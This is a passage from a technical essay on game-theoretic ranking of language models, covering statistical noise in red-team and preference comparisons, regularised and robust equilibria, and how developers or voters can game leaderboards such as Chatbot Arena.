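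These figures assume that the comparisons are independent. If 100 comparisons come from 20 items with five attempts each, and results on the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and a win rate of 0.55 is only 0.6 standard errors above 0.5. The three win rates are also correlated, because one unusual item can change A's results against both B and C. It's best to resample whole items. The evaluator draws items at random with replacement, keeps all the models' results on each drawn item together, and recomputes the three win rates. Repeating this a few thousand times gives usable standard errors and shows how often the cycle still appears.

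A suite with fewer than 30 items can't confirm a cycle at the 5% level, however clear the results are. If every model has one score per item, an item can support at most two of the three wins in a cycle, because no three numbers satisfy A > B, B > C and C > A. At least one of the three win rates must then be 2/3 or lower. In an exact binomial test, 18 wins out of 27 just miss the 5% level and 20 out of 30 just reach it. The eleven MLCommons hazards are therefore too few if they are meant to represent a wider range of hazards. If they are the only hazards of interest, the evaluator can keep them fixed and resample the prompts within each one.

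None of this protects against a judge with a consistent bias, which can produce a cycle that passes at any sample size.

### A small change can move half the weight

Noise affects the equilibrium as well as the win relation. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with a cycle of three models to which they add a true order in small amounts. The log-odds are $1+\epsilon$ for A over B, $1+\epsilon$ for B over C and $1-2\epsilon$ for C over A. Each model's weight is proportional to the payoff between the other two, so the weights of A, B and C are

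$$\left(\frac{1+\epsilon}{3},\; \frac{1-2\epsilon}{3},\; \frac{1+\epsilon}{3}\right).$$

As $\epsilon$ rises to 0.5, C's lead over A shrinks to zero and the weights reach (0.5, 0, 0.5). As soon as $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.5, A beats both B and C, and the weights become (1, 0, 0).

Moving $\epsilon$ from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers C's win rate over A from 50.5% to 49.5% and C's weight from almost a half to zero. An evaluator would need 40,000 comparisons between A and C to bring two standard errors down to half a percentage point. The ratings can jump too. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, B still has a Nash average of zero and shares first place, but just above 0.5 its Nash average is −1.5.

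The jump occurs because there are many equilibria at $\epsilon = 0.5$. A and C tie, and any mixture of the two with at least half the weight on A is unbeatable. The highest-entropy rule picks the even mixture, but A alone is also unbeatable.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove a form of continuity. If no measured payoff is off by more than $\delta$, a mixture that is unbeatable on the measured payoffs loses by at most $\delta$ in expectation on the true ones. In the example, an evaluator who measures $\epsilon$ as 0.49 when it is really 0.51 chooses a nearly even mixture of A and C. Against A, this mixture loses by only 0.02 in log-odds, or about half a percentage point. The theorem limits the loss from using the mixture, but it doesn't limit the error in the weights, support or ratings if someone publishes them as facts about the models.

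The models-against-items game behaves the same way. If every measured resistance score is within $\delta$ of the true score, the measured value of the game is within $\delta$ of the true value, but the item weights can change completely. A tiny change in scores can also change the result of the removal test. Suppose the four-item suite also contains a near-copy of I1 on which model A scores 0.21 instead of 0.20. I1 is then indispensable, because removing it raises the value from 0.600 to 0.601. If noise swaps A's two scores, the near-copy becomes indispensable and I1 becomes redundant. The size of the rise in value is much less sensitive to noise. It is the difference between two game values, so its error is at most $2\delta$. Evaluators should report it alongside the yes-or-no answer.

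A change in who votes can have the same effect as noise. In an example by Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users all prefer A to B and B to C, but English speakers prefer A to C and Spanish speakers prefer C to A, always with an 80% win rate. If 49% of the votes come from English speakers, A and C each get 49.5% of the weight, but at 51%, A gets all of it.

### The lowest score is usually too low

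The item player looks for low scores, and some scores are low only by chance. Suppose one model faces 100 items, its true resistance on each is 0.5, and the evaluator tries each item ten times. An item scores 0.1 or less with probability 11/1,024, so the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{11}{1024}\right)^{100} \approx 0.66.$$

With only one model, all the weight goes to the item with the lowest observed score. That score averages 0.125, while the true value of the game is 0.5. Even 100 attempts per item would raise the average only to about 0.37.

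The model player makes the opposite error by choosing models that scored well by luck. If eight models each have a true resistance of 0.5 on a single item and each faces ten attempts, the highest measured score averages 0.72. Red-team comparisons tend to have few models and many items, so the measured value will more often be too low than too high.

The standard remedy is to choose items using one half of the attempts and score the models on the other. In the example, the chosen item's score on the second half averages 0.5, as it should. The evaluator can swap the halves and average the two results to make use of all the data. This method corrects only for errors that vary between attempts, not for a judge's consistent mistakes.

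Splitting the attempts corrects the score but doesn't make the worst item easier to find. Suppose the model's true resistance is 0.2 on one of the 100 items and 0.5 on the rest. With five attempts per item, the model will by chance show no resistance on about three of the other items, so the evaluator picks the weak item only about 10% of the time. It is better to use the second 500 attempts on the ten lowest-scoring items, with 50 attempts each. The weak item is among these ten about half the time, and 50 attempts are enough to tell 0.2 from 0.5 fairly reliably. Selecting the lowest of the ten new scores still biases the result downward, but if all the true scores are 0.5, it averages 0.39 instead of 0.125.

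### How often an item gets weight

Another check is to resample the attempts many times, solve the game each time and record how often each item is in the support. An item that drops out in most resamples was selected because of a small difference in scores.

A high frequency is less convincing, because resampling starts from the observed scores and so keeps their random error. In the 100-item example, a typical result has one item at 0.1, four at 0.2, twelve at 0.3 and the rest higher. The item at 0.1 would have the lowest score, alone or tied, in about 50% of the resamples. If the evaluator ran the whole test again, however, that item would have the lowest score only about 2.5% of the time, the same as any other item. A safer check is whether an item gets weight in both halves of the attempts.

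### Regularised equilibria

One can also change the game so that the weights move gradually. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, do this in NashEval, a method for choosing the top models separately for each prompt or group of users. Each player pays a penalty for concentrated weights, so the payoff becomes

$$\pi^{\mathsf T} A q - \Omega(\pi) + \Omega(q), \qquad \Omega(\pi) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \pi_i^2,$$

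where $\pi$ and $q$ are the two players' mixtures of models. Ma and colleagues also allow an extra term for each model's cost. For any positive $\lambda$, there is exactly one equilibrium. If $\pi$ is the equilibrium for payoffs $A$ and $\pi'$ the equilibrium for payoffs $A'$, then

$$\|\pi - \pi'\| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\|(A - A')\,\pi'\|.$$

The theorem of Balduzzi and colleagues lacks this guarantee about weights. In their example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, moving $\epsilon$ from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the weights from (0.51, 0.01, 0.48) to (0.60, 0, 0.40). A gets all the weight only when $\epsilon$ reaches 0.55.

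The guarantee weakens quickly as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the same step takes A from half the weight to all of it, and the bound is useless because it exceeds the largest possible distance between two mixtures. Ma and colleagues used 0.01 when they analysed costs, but with win margins, not log-odds, as payoffs. In simulations, they found no significant change in performance for values from 0 to 0.01 and slightly worse performance above that. They measured how beatable the mixtures were and how well the mixtures identified the true winners, but not whether the weights stayed the same on new data.

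The main experiment used ten language models, 8,742 prompts from RouterBench and preferences sampled from three judges. Exploitability is the largest expected margin by which an opponent can beat a mixture. It was 0.380 for NashEval, 0.395 for the best Bradley-Terry version and 0.423 for a single maximal lottery across all prompts. At 0.380, the best opponent still wins 69% of comparisons, so finding the top models for a single prompt is evidently hard. A simpler Bradley-Terry version beat NashEval by 0.014 in direct comparison. The experiment gives some reason to choose models separately for each prompt, but it doesn't show that the penalty makes results more reliable.

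The penalty also makes the equilibrium sensitive to copies again. Balduzzi and colleagues had already noted this about another way of smoothing it. If A and C tie, each gets half the weight. If a copy of C is added, each of the three gets a third, so C and its copy together get two thirds.

NashEval weights models, but one could add the same penalty to the item player's problem. This would make the weights more stable but would not remove the selection error. In the typical 100-item result above, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ would spread the weight over 17 items and raise the measured score from 0.1 to 0.21, far below the true 0.5. The evaluator would still need separate attempts for scoring.

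### Robust maximal lotteries

The lottery that Khalaf and colleagues proposed for different groups of users belongs to a wider family. These robust lotteries keep the original game but look for the mixture with the best worst case over a whole set $\mathcal{M}$ of plausible win margins:

$$\max_p \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \; \min_q \; p^{\mathsf T} M q.$$

In the version for groups, the win margins within each group are fixed and the groups' shares of the votes are uncertain. A parameter $\rho$ sets how much of the total share can move between groups. At $\rho = 0$ the method gives the ordinary maximal lottery, and at $\rho = 1$ any mix of groups is possible.

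At $\rho = 1$, the robust lottery for the English and Spanish example puts 2/3 on A, 1/3 on B and nothing on C. It wins at least 40% of comparisons against any opponent in either group. A alone would win only 20% against C among Spanish speakers, and an even mixture of A and C would win 35% in its worst case. The weights no longer depend on the share of English speakers, so the jump at 50% is gone. But the support is harder to read as a list of top models. It includes B, which loses to A in both groups, because B beats C, the only model that beats A in either group.

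Khalaf and colleagues computed such lotteries from some LMArena votes and tested them on others. Raising $\rho$ improved the result for the worst-off language group and slightly lowered it for the best-off. The gap between win rates on the fitting votes and the test votes fell from about 6% to about 2%.

They also prove a bound on how much a robust lottery can lose if the groups' shares come from a limited sample. With four groups and 10,000 votes, an opponent could still win up to 59% of comparisons at 95% confidence, so the bound is loose. It also assumes that the win rates within each group are exact. Their definition does allow for errors in the win rates themselves. If each measured margin $M_{ij}$ may be off by up to $\delta_{ij}$, one maximises $t$ subject to

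$$\sum_i p_i\,(M_{ij} - \delta_{ij}) \ge t \quad \text{for every opponent } j.$$

This is still a linear program. The equivalent for a red-team suite is to replace each resistance score with the lower end of its confidence interval. This gives a cautious guarantee but makes items with few attempts look harder than they are.

### Filtering out inconsistent comparisons

Huang and colleagues tried to remove cycles before computing a ranking. They took the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversational test with eight categories, and had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each. A judge then compared all 190 pairs of 20 models on every version. For each version, they counted the cycles of three and four models, excluding those consisting only of ties. They kept the 25 most consistent of the 50 versions in each category and fitted a Bradley-Terry rating to random sets of 20 of them.

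Distance from Chatbot Arena's ranking is measured on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (reversed). Filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.083 to 0.070 with a smaller open judge. For GPT-5, almost all of the reduction came from the extraction and writing categories. Filtering increased the distance for humanities and had little net effect across the other five categories. Ranking models by the number of rivals they beat, without any filtering, gave average distances of 0.065 with GPT-5 and 0.074 with the smaller judge.

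Huang and colleagues also support filtering with a theorem. If there is a true order and errors are random, a majority vote needs about half as many sets of comparisons to recover the order when every set is free of cycles. But with 20 models and comparisons that are right 90% of the time, only about one set in 50 million would contain no cycle. In practice, the method can only keep the sets with the fewest cycles, which the theorem doesn't cover.

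Filtering can remove real cycles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if the true preferences are cyclic, the result is only the closest consistent ranking. The filter treats real cyclic preferences on a single prompt as errors, including those of a judge that weighs several criteria. A cycle that arises because models are good at different prompts is more likely to survive, since the preferences on each prompt are consistent. But it can still disappear if the filter removes one kind of prompt more often than others. In Condorcet's table, dropping item 3 removes the cycle because A then ties with both B and C.

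Paraphrases are more useful if the evaluator keeps them all and checks whether the same cycle recurs. If coin tosses decided every comparison, a particular cycle would appear in all five versions of a question once in 32,768 cases. A cycle that recurs in all five is therefore unlikely to be noise, although a biased judge could still be the cause.

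## How developers and contributors can game the result

Many leaderboards let outsiders submit models, prompts or votes, and developers have good reason to want a high rank. How far someone can shift the result depends on what they control and how the evaluator computes the ranking.

### Copies

In the cycle that Balduzzi and colleagues used to explain Nash averaging, adding a copy of C lowers A's average log-odds from zero to −1.15 and raises B's from zero to 1.15. As ratings, these averages predict that B beats A 91% of the time, although A wins 99% of the time. With ten copies of C in total, B's average would reach 3.45. B's developer can therefore raise B's rating by submitting more versions of a model that B beats, an incentive that Nash averaging removes.

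Copied prompts can do similar damage. Liu and colleagues tried to lower Gemini 1.5 Pro's rank by adding copies of prompts, drawn at random but weighted heavily towards those on which it did badly. A prompt on which the model averaged −0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about 148 times as likely to be drawn as one on which it averaged 0. The copies lowered the model in the Elo ranking but left it first in the equilibrium rankings, even when they made up half of all prompts.

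This protection depends on how the evaluator selects the equilibrium. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary entropy instead of their own measure, the copies changed the equilibrium rankings. They use the game of chicken to illustrate the problem. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. In two of the game's equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, which has the highest entropy, each swerves with probability 11/12. But if "straight" is listed twice as an option, a driver who goes straight can split the probability between the two entries. The first two equilibria then have higher entropy than the third (0.693 compared with 0.689), so choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy gives a different outcome.

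Liu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover near-copies of a prompt, so they tested these by adding random noise of up to 0.01 to the payoffs of copied prompts. Even with 1,000 near-copies, the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, while the Elo rankings became more and more distorted. This is encouraging, but the noise was at most 0.5% of the payoff range, and rewording a prompt could easily change its payoffs by more.

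In the two-player game, if every model's score on each near-copy is within $\delta$ of its score on the original, the value of the game falls by at most $\delta$, however many near-copies someone adds. This is because, for any item weights in the enlarged suite, moving each near-copy's weight to its original changes each model's weighted score by at most $\delta$.

However, the guarantee applies to true scores, not measured ones. Suppose a model withstands 80% of attempts on each of 100 rewordings of an attack, and the evaluator tries each rewording ten times. By chance, the lowest of the 100 measured scores will average only 45%. A contributor can therefore make a model look weaker than it is by adding many rewordings to the suite. Pooling the attempts on similar prompts prevents this.

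### New items that only a rival fails

Ignoring copies doesn't protect the result from a new item. In the earlier example, model D is the sole winner on I1, I2 and I3, but adding I4, which D withstands only 10% of the time, produces a four-way tie. A's developer could cause this by finding and submitting I4.

With plain averages, the damage grows with the number of such items. With one, D is still slightly ahead, at 0.700 to 0.675, but a second item with the same scores puts D last, at 0.58 against 0.72. The second item has no effect in the two-player game.

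The game also keeps D among the winners. In general, if every optimal mixture on the old suite includes the rival, and every other model scores above the new value of the game on the added item, then every optimal mixture on the new suite also includes the rival. If one didn't, the model player could replace a small part of it with an optimal mixture from the old suite. This would raise the guaranteed score on the old items and keep the score on the new item above the value, so the mixture would guarantee more than the value of the game, which is impossible. An item that only the rival fails can therefore end the rival's sole lead but can't remove it from the tie for first place.

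An attack that works on D nine times out of ten exposes a real weakness, and a red-team suite should include it. The comparison becomes unfair when contributors search for weaknesses in only one model. If A's developer tries a thousand attacks on D and none on A, D will look worse even if both models have the same number of weaknesses. An evaluator can reduce this bias by searching equally hard for attacks on each model, or by requiring contributors to submit items before they learn which models fail them.

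### Weaker models

In the two-player game, adding a model that does no better than an existing one on any item changes neither the value nor the optimal item weights. The existing model can replace the new one in any mixture without lowering the mixture's score on any item. The new model's weighted score also can't exceed the existing model's, so any item weights that were optimal stay optimal. This assumes that the evaluator doesn't rescale the scores after adding the model.

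The same is not true of the three-player game. Marris and colleagues prove that a model can't receive a higher deviation rating than one that does at least as well on every item. But a weaker model can still change how the others rank. Suppose A and B take two items, and someone then adds model E, which fails both:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Rating without E | Rating with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
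| Model B | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | | −0.69 |

Without E, a model that fails everything, B is first. Half the time, the mediator draws item 1 with model A for both players. The other half, it draws item 2 with A for one player and B for the other. Under these probabilities, a player who commits to A loses 0.20 on average and one who commits to B loses 0.10. When E is available, the mediator can sometimes pair it with the model that does well on the drawn item, which creates large separations on both items. The probabilities then change, and A and B tie. A's developer could therefore move A from second place to joint first by submitting E.

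Developers might game the king-and-rebel version by entering a second, slightly weaker version of their model. The rebel gets the worst payoff for choosing the same model as the king, so it may choose the weaker version instead. In the results for Qwen3-8B given earlier, ThinkSafe came first because it beat OPSA on iterative search. Suppose OPSA's developer enters another version that withstands 98.8% of attempts with human-written templates instead of 99.3%, and otherwise scores the same. OPSA then comes first in an equilibrium where the king picks OPSA, the rebel picks the weaker version and the item player picks templates. The rebel loses by 0.5 points, where ThinkSafe would lose by 0.7, and no player gains by switching. The equilibrium with ThinkSafe in first place still exists, so the ranking depends on which equilibrium the method selects.

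An exact copy of OPSA under a new name would also create an equilibrium with OPSA first, unless the evaluator applied the rebel's penalty to copies. An evaluator should therefore check whether any two entries are versions of the same model before solving this game.

### Training on the items that count

A developer who knows the item weights knows which items to train on. In the table of items I1 to I4, models A, B and C tie at 0.6, and each is weak against one attack. If A learns to withstand I1 and its score on that item rises from 0.2 to 0.9, A scores at least 0.8 on every item and is the only winner, with a game value of 0.8.

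If A has learned only the exact wording of I1, a new variant will reveal this. Suppose A still scores 0.2 on the variant and the other models score 0.8, as they did on the original. Adding the variant then brings the value back to 0.6 and restores the three-way tie. If A also does well on the variant, it probably no longer has the weakness, and it deserves its higher rank.

Partial learning helps less. If A's score on I1 rises only to 0.5, the value rises to 0.65, but all three models still tie. A's probability in the optimal mixture increases from a third to a half. A wins alone only if its score on I1 is above 0.8.

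A plain average gives developers much less reason to train on a single item than the game does. In a suite of 264 prompts, raising one score by 0.7 adds less than 0.003 to the average. In the game, a comparison of eight models may depend on eight prompts or fewer. Once those prompts are published, every developer can see where a little training will have the most effect.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* provides some evidence that such training works, although for a whole type of prompt rather than single items. The researchers, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share from Chatbot Arena. As this share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

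LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a judge model instead of human voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had argued that ArenaHard's scores correlate very closely with Chatbot Arena's. But a correlation across ordinary models doesn't prove that a model trained for one test will also improve on the other. The study's experiment shows that developers can train for a known type of prompt, but the size of the gain may not carry over to human votes.

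### Reserve variants and secrecy

To detect this kind of training, an evaluator can keep an unpublished variant of every item that receives weight and compare each model's scores on the published and unpublished versions. With ten attempts on each version, a drop from 0.9 to 0.2 is more than four standard errors. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 needs about 100 attempts on each version to reach two standard errors. The evaluator should also check that other models score about the same on both versions, because the unpublished one may be harder.

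Reserve variants don't stay secret for long, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt an evaluator sends it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that on Chatbot Arena, such developers can collect all the prompts their models receive, whereas those who rely on another company to run their models may have to ask for a 20% sample. Submitting more models also brings in more prompts; in the paper's test, the share collected rose from 5.9% with one model to 19.4% with three. Once an evaluator has sent a reserve variant to a developer's servers, it is safest to assume that the developer knows it.

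Secrecy also makes results harder to check, because outsiders can't notice that a hidden item is ambiguous or that the judge scores it wrongly. A single faulty item has little effect on a plain average, but it could receive most of the weight in the game. One compromise is to publish the whole score table with code names for the items, so that anyone can solve the game and confirm the value and the weights. An independent auditor can check the prompts and the scoring, and the evaluator can release old items when new ones replace them.

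I think it makes sense to keep only the variants secret.

 Outsiders can then test the original items themselves, and a model that has merely memorised them will still do badly on the variants.

### Choosing the best of many private tests

A developer can also improve a score by testing many versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined two million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants there shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google had tested ten between January and March.

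Even if all the variants are equally good, the highest measured score is too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test in which the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, was entered twice under different names and scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by keeping the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

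The size of the effect is disputed. The study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65. Noise alone would produce a much smaller gain. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. LMArena estimates 11 points for this case.

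Larger gains therefore require variants that actually differ in how much voters like them. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best model. But the model voters like best may not be the one available to the public. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

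The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, stated in its March 2024 policy that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. LMArena later agreed to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* now does so. Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for not addressing the main problem, which is that developers can leave their worse results unpublished.

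Later rules address part of this. By late 2025, LMArena (since renamed Arena) marked scores based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived. Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

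New votes correct the score because they were not used to choose the variant, but the correction is slow if the site pools them with the old votes. If the score has a bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes, another 2,000 votes reduce the bias only to about 7. Using only the new votes would remove it at once. Neither approach reveals how many variants a developer tested, so *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every result and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

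### Forged votes and fragile leads

Voters can manipulate a leaderboard without submitting any models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. In one simulation with about 27,000 new votes, rigging moved a model up 15 places, while honest voting moved it up only one. A Bradley-Terry fit makes rigging easier because it links all the ratings, so a vote on two models can affect the rank of a third.

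Min and colleagues warned the operators in September 2024 and did not interfere with the live site. They tested several defences and concluded that better ones were needed. The live site checks for bots and unusual voting patterns, so an attack there would probably need more votes than in the simulations.

Replacing the ratings with a win relation would not solve the problem. With 129 models there are 8,256 pairs, so 1.7 million votes average about 206 per pair. If one model leads another by 55% to 45%, about 21 extra votes for the loser would reverse the result. A manipulator who reverses a Condorcet winner's narrowest win can create a cycle that includes it, if the model that now beats it loses to some third model. A maximal lottery would then divide its weight among several models.

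Some leads are so small that a few votes can decide first place without anyone cheating. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the difference between two ratings, removed the most influential votes and fitted the ratings again. On one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to change the leader. The second fit confirms the change, but the method can miss other sets of votes that would also change the leader.

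A lead that depends on two votes is effectively a tie, even if neither vote was wrong. Over 1,000 comparisons, chance alone typically changes a model's number of wins by about 16. MT-Bench's rankings were more robust, which Huang, Shen and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully written prompts. Rankings based on judge models were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on human votes.

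A similar check is easy for a win relation. For each pair, the evaluator can report how many votes would reverse the result, and treat the win as a tie if a handful would be enough.
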